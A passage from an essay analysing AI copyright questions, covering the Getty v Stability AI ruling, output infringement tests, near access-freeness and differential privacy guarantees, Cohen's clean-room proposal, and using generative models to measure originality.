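A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in a case about Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued the model's developer, Stability AI, but dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an infringing copy, because making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

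The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" under the relevant law can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025) in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store or reproduce any of the protected works and "has never done so", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

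This helps Haviv and colleagues less than the result suggests. It leaves open what would follow if a model did store a work, as the Munich judges found one had. It is also hard to reconcile "has never done so" with the photograph of Lotz, which came from an early version of Stable Diffusion. The court does give them some support on prior knowledge. Getty had obtained images bearing its watermark by imitating real Getty captions, and Haviv and colleagues say the court recognised this as a limitation. On the user's act, the ruling goes against them, though only for trade marks. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability, not the person who typed the prompt, responsible for the watermarks.

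Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy, a point the court thought could have "far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). If Getty wins on that ground, a model could be unlawful in the UK without having memorized anything. The case was about to reach the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

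The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon either. In a case about Google's Gemini, the court's Advocate General advised the judges in November 2026 not to answer the questions about training, according to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026).

### Whether a copy in the weights could be lawful

Some legal scholars would avoid the technical dispute. Oren Bracha argues that copyright protects expression, so it does not apply to a physical reproduction inside a machine. Others say that a copy does not use the work "as a work" if it communicates nothing to anyone. Haviv and colleagues report these arguments but base their own argument on what the experiments can prove.

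Fair use may give Elkin-Koren a stronger argument than the claim that a model contains no copies. In the Google Books case, the court accepted a database of complete scans partly because Google restricted what searchers could see. A developer could likewise argue that effective filters restrict what a model's users can see, even if its weights contain long passages. This argument would not protect a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

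The same approach would probably suit Israel. Israeli law defines copying broadly, so it would be hard to deny that a model contains a copy of a text that it reproduces at length on request. The developer would then have to show that section 19 permits that copy.

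## When does an AI output infringe copyright?

In Elkin-Koren's view, an AI output may draw heavily on somebody's work if it takes only what copyright doesn't protect, or if fair use or another exception applies. An American author who sues over an output must show that the model had access to her work and that the output is substantially similar to the work's protected expression.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe three situations where heavy borrowing is lawful:

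- **The copyright has expired.** Anyone may then use the work.
- **The output takes only ideas, facts or methods.** In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), a playwright could not stop a film about a Jewish and an Irish father who quarrel and whose children marry, because her plot was too general to own. In *Nash v. CBS* (1990), a broadcaster was free to use a writer's theory about the gangster John Dillinger, along with the evidence he had gathered for it.
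- **The output takes protected expression lawfully.** The amount may be trivial, or the use may be fair, as a parody can be. But even a few words can be too many if they are the heart of a work, and the paper's example is "E.T. Phone Home".

The second situation also covers outputs that replicate a creator's general style but no specific work, which Bracha places outside copyright.

### Thin and thick protection

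How similar an output must be to a work to infringe its copyright depends on how much original expression the work contains. American judges filter out the work's facts, ideas and stock elements, then compare what is left with the defendant's work. If little is left, the work has "thin" protection and only near-identical copying infringes, whereas the "thick" protection given to a work with a great deal left also covers looser imitation.

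In their 2026 paper, Haviv and colleagues give a news report as an example of thin protection and a novel as an example of thick protection. A chatbot can restate the facts of a news report in new words without infringing, but it may infringe if it repeats a distinctive paragraph. A retelling of a novel can infringe even in new words if it keeps the distinctive characters, their relationships and the structure of the story. The categories are rough, since a long magazine feature may contain far more original expression than a short report of a football match.

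The difference affects how researchers should test models. A search for long runs of identical words suits news reports, but it would miss an unauthorized sequel that reuses a novelist's characters without repeating her sentences. Haviv and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge the risk of infringement from outputs, by asking four questions:

1. Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
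2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does it persist across diverse prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

The first two questions closely follow the law. The third measures how often a developer is likely to face claims, since one infringing output can be enough for a lawsuit. The authors treat the answers as signs of risk, not as findings of infringement. They also say that no court has ruled decisively on outputs, but the Munich court had already held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT produced.

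Computer scientists had already tried to answer the fourth question with a mathematical guarantee, and Elkin-Koren had argued that such a guarantee should not decide whether an output infringes.

### Differential privacy and near access-freeness

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, which Elkin-Koren wrote with Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran, examines two such guarantees. Differential privacy compares two training sets, S and S′, that differ in a single item. A training algorithm A is differentially private if, for every possible event E,

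P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^α · P[A(S′) ∈ E] + β,

and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. The numbers α and β set how strict the guarantee is. If α is 0.1 and β is zero, for example, adding one novel to the training set can raise the probability of any event by at most about 10.5%. The event might be that the model infringes that novel's copyright. If this would almost never happen without the novel in the training set, it will almost never happen with it.

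Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness (NAF) as a guarantee better suited to copyright. For each protected work c, somebody chooses a "safe" model q_c, such as one that never saw c. A model p then satisfies NAF if, for every such work and every output z,

p(z) ≤ e^α · q_c(z).

NAF applies to a model's outputs and limits only increases in their probability. A model could hold its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy NAF, as long as its outputs did not reveal this. NAF therefore fits Elkin-Koren's focus on outputs better than differential privacy does.

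Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. They divide the training data so that no protected work is in both halves, and train one model on each half. For every output, the final model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorized work half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither ever produces the other's memorized work, so the final model produces neither.

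### Blocking too much and too little

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that these guarantees limit a work's influence even when copyright law allows or encourages it, as with parody. If Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" is in only one half of the data, the model trained on the other half has almost no chance of producing a recognisable parody of it. The final model then has almost no chance either, although the Supreme Court has held that such a parody can be fair use.

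The objection is weaker for ideas. An idea that many authors use will be in both halves, so both models can learn it. The method mainly suppresses ideas and facts that come from a single source, such as the theory about Dillinger.

The guarantees can also fail to prevent infringement. Lynn Goldsmith licensed her photograph of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration by Andy Warhol, who made 16 portraits from it. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over the licensing of one portrait, the US Supreme Court sided with Goldsmith on the first fair use factor. Elkin-Koren and colleagues imagine a model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on the photograph. Its output could still copy Goldsmith's original expression from the portraits, and this could infringe her copyright even if the portraits themselves were fair use.

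Vyas and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their definition of a safe model can exclude every item that contains material from the protected work, including the portraits. This would be difficult in practice, because somebody would have to find every adaptation, excerpt and imitation of every protected work in a vast dataset.

### When two safe models disagree

Elkin-Koren and colleagues also prove a limit on NAF in Proposition 2. The proposition uses total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outputs. The distance is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never produce the same output.

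Suppose that two safe models are 0.99 apart. The proof then takes three steps:

1. There is a set of outputs, E, that the first model produces with a probability at least 0.99 higher than the second. The second model therefore produces E at most 1% of the time, and the first produces anything outside E at most 1% of the time.
2. Any third model must produce either E or its opposite at least half the time.
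3. Whichever it is, one of the safe models produces that set at most 1% of the time. At least one output in the set must therefore be at least 50 times as likely under the third model as under that safe model.

In general, a model that satisfies NAF for both safe models needs a factor e^α of at least 1/(2(1 − d)), where d is the distance between the safe models. At a distance of 0.99, the factor must be at least 50, so α must be at least 3.9. The method that Vyas and colleagues propose guarantees a factor of no more than 1/(1 − d), which is 100 here, at most twice the theoretical minimum.

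A factor of 50 or 100 may not matter. If a safe model has a one in a trillion chance of copying a novel, a hundred times that is still one in ten billion. Elkin-Koren and colleagues say there is "no hope" of a NAF model when the safe models are far apart. That claim is too strong for a distance of 0.99, because the guarantee becomes useless only when the distance is extremely close to 1. This can happen with long texts, where small differences between two models add up with each word.

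The proposition also creates a problem for an obvious fix, which is to let the safe model for Orbison's song learn enough from the song to parody it. NAF also compares the final model with the safe models for every other work. If any of those had learned nothing from the song, the parody would again be too improbable, and NAF would block it. Developers could avoid this by letting every safe model learn permitted things from every work. But they would then have to define what is permitted, which is the legal question that the guarantee was supposed to simplify.

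### The clean-room reply

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026), Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, agrees that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy but calls the claim that it can a "straw man". Vyas and colleagues had indeed set fair use aside and said that their method could not rule out infringement in all settings. Cohen wants a condition strong enough to prevent infringement. Such a condition can be useful even if it blocks some lawful outputs, but it fails if it allows copying.

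This is a good defence of the guarantees as safety measures, and it is compatible with Elkin-Koren and colleagues' warning against adopting them as the standard for infringement. Courts should not treat every parody as infringement just because a cautious company may accept a model that cannot write parodies. Under Elkin-Koren's theory of user rights, even voluntary adoption of the guarantees harms users, because they lose lawful uses, as they do when a website's filter removes a lawful video.

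Cohen criticizes NAF itself more harshly, proving that a NAF model can still reproduce its training data word for word. In one construction, the user types only a description of a book's ideas and receives the text of the book. In another, each answer reveals a tiny amount of the training data, so a user can eventually reconstruct all of it. Cohen built these models to expose gaps in the definition, so they do not show that ordinary NAF models behave this way. Cohen also endorses Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal objection that a defendant who copied a work is not excused just because he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

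Cohen's alternative is a guarantee modeled on a practice at software companies, which keep their engineers away from a rival's code so that any similarity must be a coincidence. It compares the real model with one that had no access to a given work or anything derived from it. If a user would have only a small chance of copying the work with the model without access, the guarantee keeps that chance small with the real model too.

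Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this guarantee if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain Goldsmith's photograph or one of Warhol's portraits, but not both. This requirement deals with the problem Elkin-Koren and colleagues raised.

With 200,000 copyrighted works and a typical privacy setting (ε = 5, where ε plays the role of α above), the user's risk can be about 30 million times what it would be in the clean room. To keep it below 10%, her clean-room risk must be below about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, which does not match the paper's formula. Cohen also considers it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, and sees more promise in fine-tuning existing models on tens of thousands of items.

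### Using models to identify generic expression

In *Copyright Regenerated*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren argue that courts protect too much because they have no consistent way to tell original expression from generic expression. Uncertainty about how courts will rule also leads cautious people to buy licences they do not need. Generative models learn which combinations of words, shapes or sounds are common, so Hacohen and Elkin-Koren suggest using these models to score a work's originality. Judges would still decide how much of the work to protect, using the score as evidence.

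The proposal depends on what they call the genericity principle, that an expression deserves less protection as it becomes more common. They argue on economic grounds that letting one person control an expression that has become part of the shared language burdens everyone who wants to communicate. In *Acuff-Rose v. Jostens* (1998), for instance, a court let a company use the phrase "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because it had become a cliché.

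### Early experiments with GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024), Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, including Elkin-Koren, tried out the idea with several small demonstrations.

The researchers first trained a version of Stable Diffusion on 10,000 pictures containing either two or ten circles. It then produced 1,000 pictures, some with other numbers of circles, but two and ten appeared more often. They also used the public version of Stable Diffusion to fill in hidden parts of pictures. When they hid a dog on a bench, it drew an empty bench. When they hid the apple in René Magritte's *The Son of Man*, it mostly drew men's faces, even when given the painting's title. These results fit the theory, since empty benches and uncovered faces are more common than Magritte's apple.

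The team also gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the beginnings of idioms. After "put words in someone's", it gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74. But after "play it by", it rated "yourself" more likely than "ear", with a probability of 0.37 for "yourself". The team presents this as another example of the model's bias towards common patterns, but it is a problem for the proposal, because a court relying on GPT-2 might have thought the stock phrase "play it by ear" was unusual.

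*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues, 2024), a second study also co-written by Elkin-Koren, offers a more systematic measure by counting how many new "words", or tokens, Stable Diffusion needs to reconstruct an image. The tokens are strings of numbers that the researchers adjust until the model can draw the image, without changing the rest of the model. The more unusual the image, the more tokens it should need.

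For each number of tokens, the team generated 20 images and used software to measure how closely they resembled the original. They also checked that the tokens worked in new prompts, such as one asking for a cat in the scene, to rule out overfitting to one picture. They tested the method on artificial images of coloured shapes, where they knew exactly how common each combination was. They also tested it on real pictures of houses, artworks, animals, sport and people, which they had sorted into common and original. They report a correlation between the number of tokens and originality.

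These are early tests on old models, such as GPT-2 from 2019. The results show that the models' scores reflect how common something is, but not that the scores would match a judge's decisions. In 2026, Haviv and colleagues still described the approach as a possible strategy and reported no new measurements. A newer model would probably complete "play it by ear" correctly, but it might also complete more protected passages from memory, which would make them look generic too.

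### Why common does not mean unoriginal

In copyright law, a work is original if its author created it with at least a little creativity, however many people copied it later. The token study's main example shows how a frequency score can be misleading. Van Gogh's *Starry Night* needs only one token, so the method classes it with common images. But the painting is common because people have reproduced it so often, not because many artists independently painted the same sky. Its copyright expired long ago, so the score doesn't affect its protection. But a famous photograph still in copyright could get the same score, and its owner would lose protection because it had been reproduced so widely.

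Hacohen and Elkin-Koren acknowledge that others reject their view of popularity. They quote the legal scholar Arthur Miller, whose brief in *Google v. Oracle*, a Supreme Court case about Google's copying of Java code, objected to treating the use of a work as necessary "whenever it is popular". Google won in 2021 on fair use. The Court assumed without deciding that copyright covered the code, so the case gives limited support to the idea that popular expression loses its protection.

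In 2024, Elkin-Koren and Hacohen wrote that even a highly complex work could become fully generic and probably keep protection only against verbatim copying. The 2026 paper is more careful. It says that "popularity alone does not eliminate protection" and that well-known characters can remain strongly protected. This rule is better, but it can't be applied with a frequency score, because Super Mario and a stock wizard with a long beard may both be very common in the training data.

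Rarity in the training data is an equally poor guide to what copyright protects. An obscure fact or an unusual bookkeeping method may rarely appear in the data, yet copyright protects neither. Training sets also favour some cultures over others. A model trained mostly on English text could rate a stock character from Amharic folk tales as highly original, and the first person to use that character in an English novel might then receive too much protection.

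Hacohen and colleagues recognise that the data must reflect the culture accurately. They suggest removing duplicates and pirated works, covering each field fully and updating the dataset as tastes change. Removing duplicates would help with *Starry Night*, but it would leave thousands of fan drawings of a popular character. Updates could create a problem if they included AI outputs, because enough imitations of one novelist would make her expression look generic.

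A better measure would count how many authors arrived at an expression independently, and when. It would treat fan drawings as evidence of one creator's influence, and a wizard's beard, which appears in centuries of unrelated stories, as generic. This would require records of where each work came from and what its author had seen, which cannot be recovered from a model's probabilities. Until researchers have such records, a court could reasonably use a model to find possible examples of stock expression, but it should have a human expert trace their history before reducing anyone's copyright protection.
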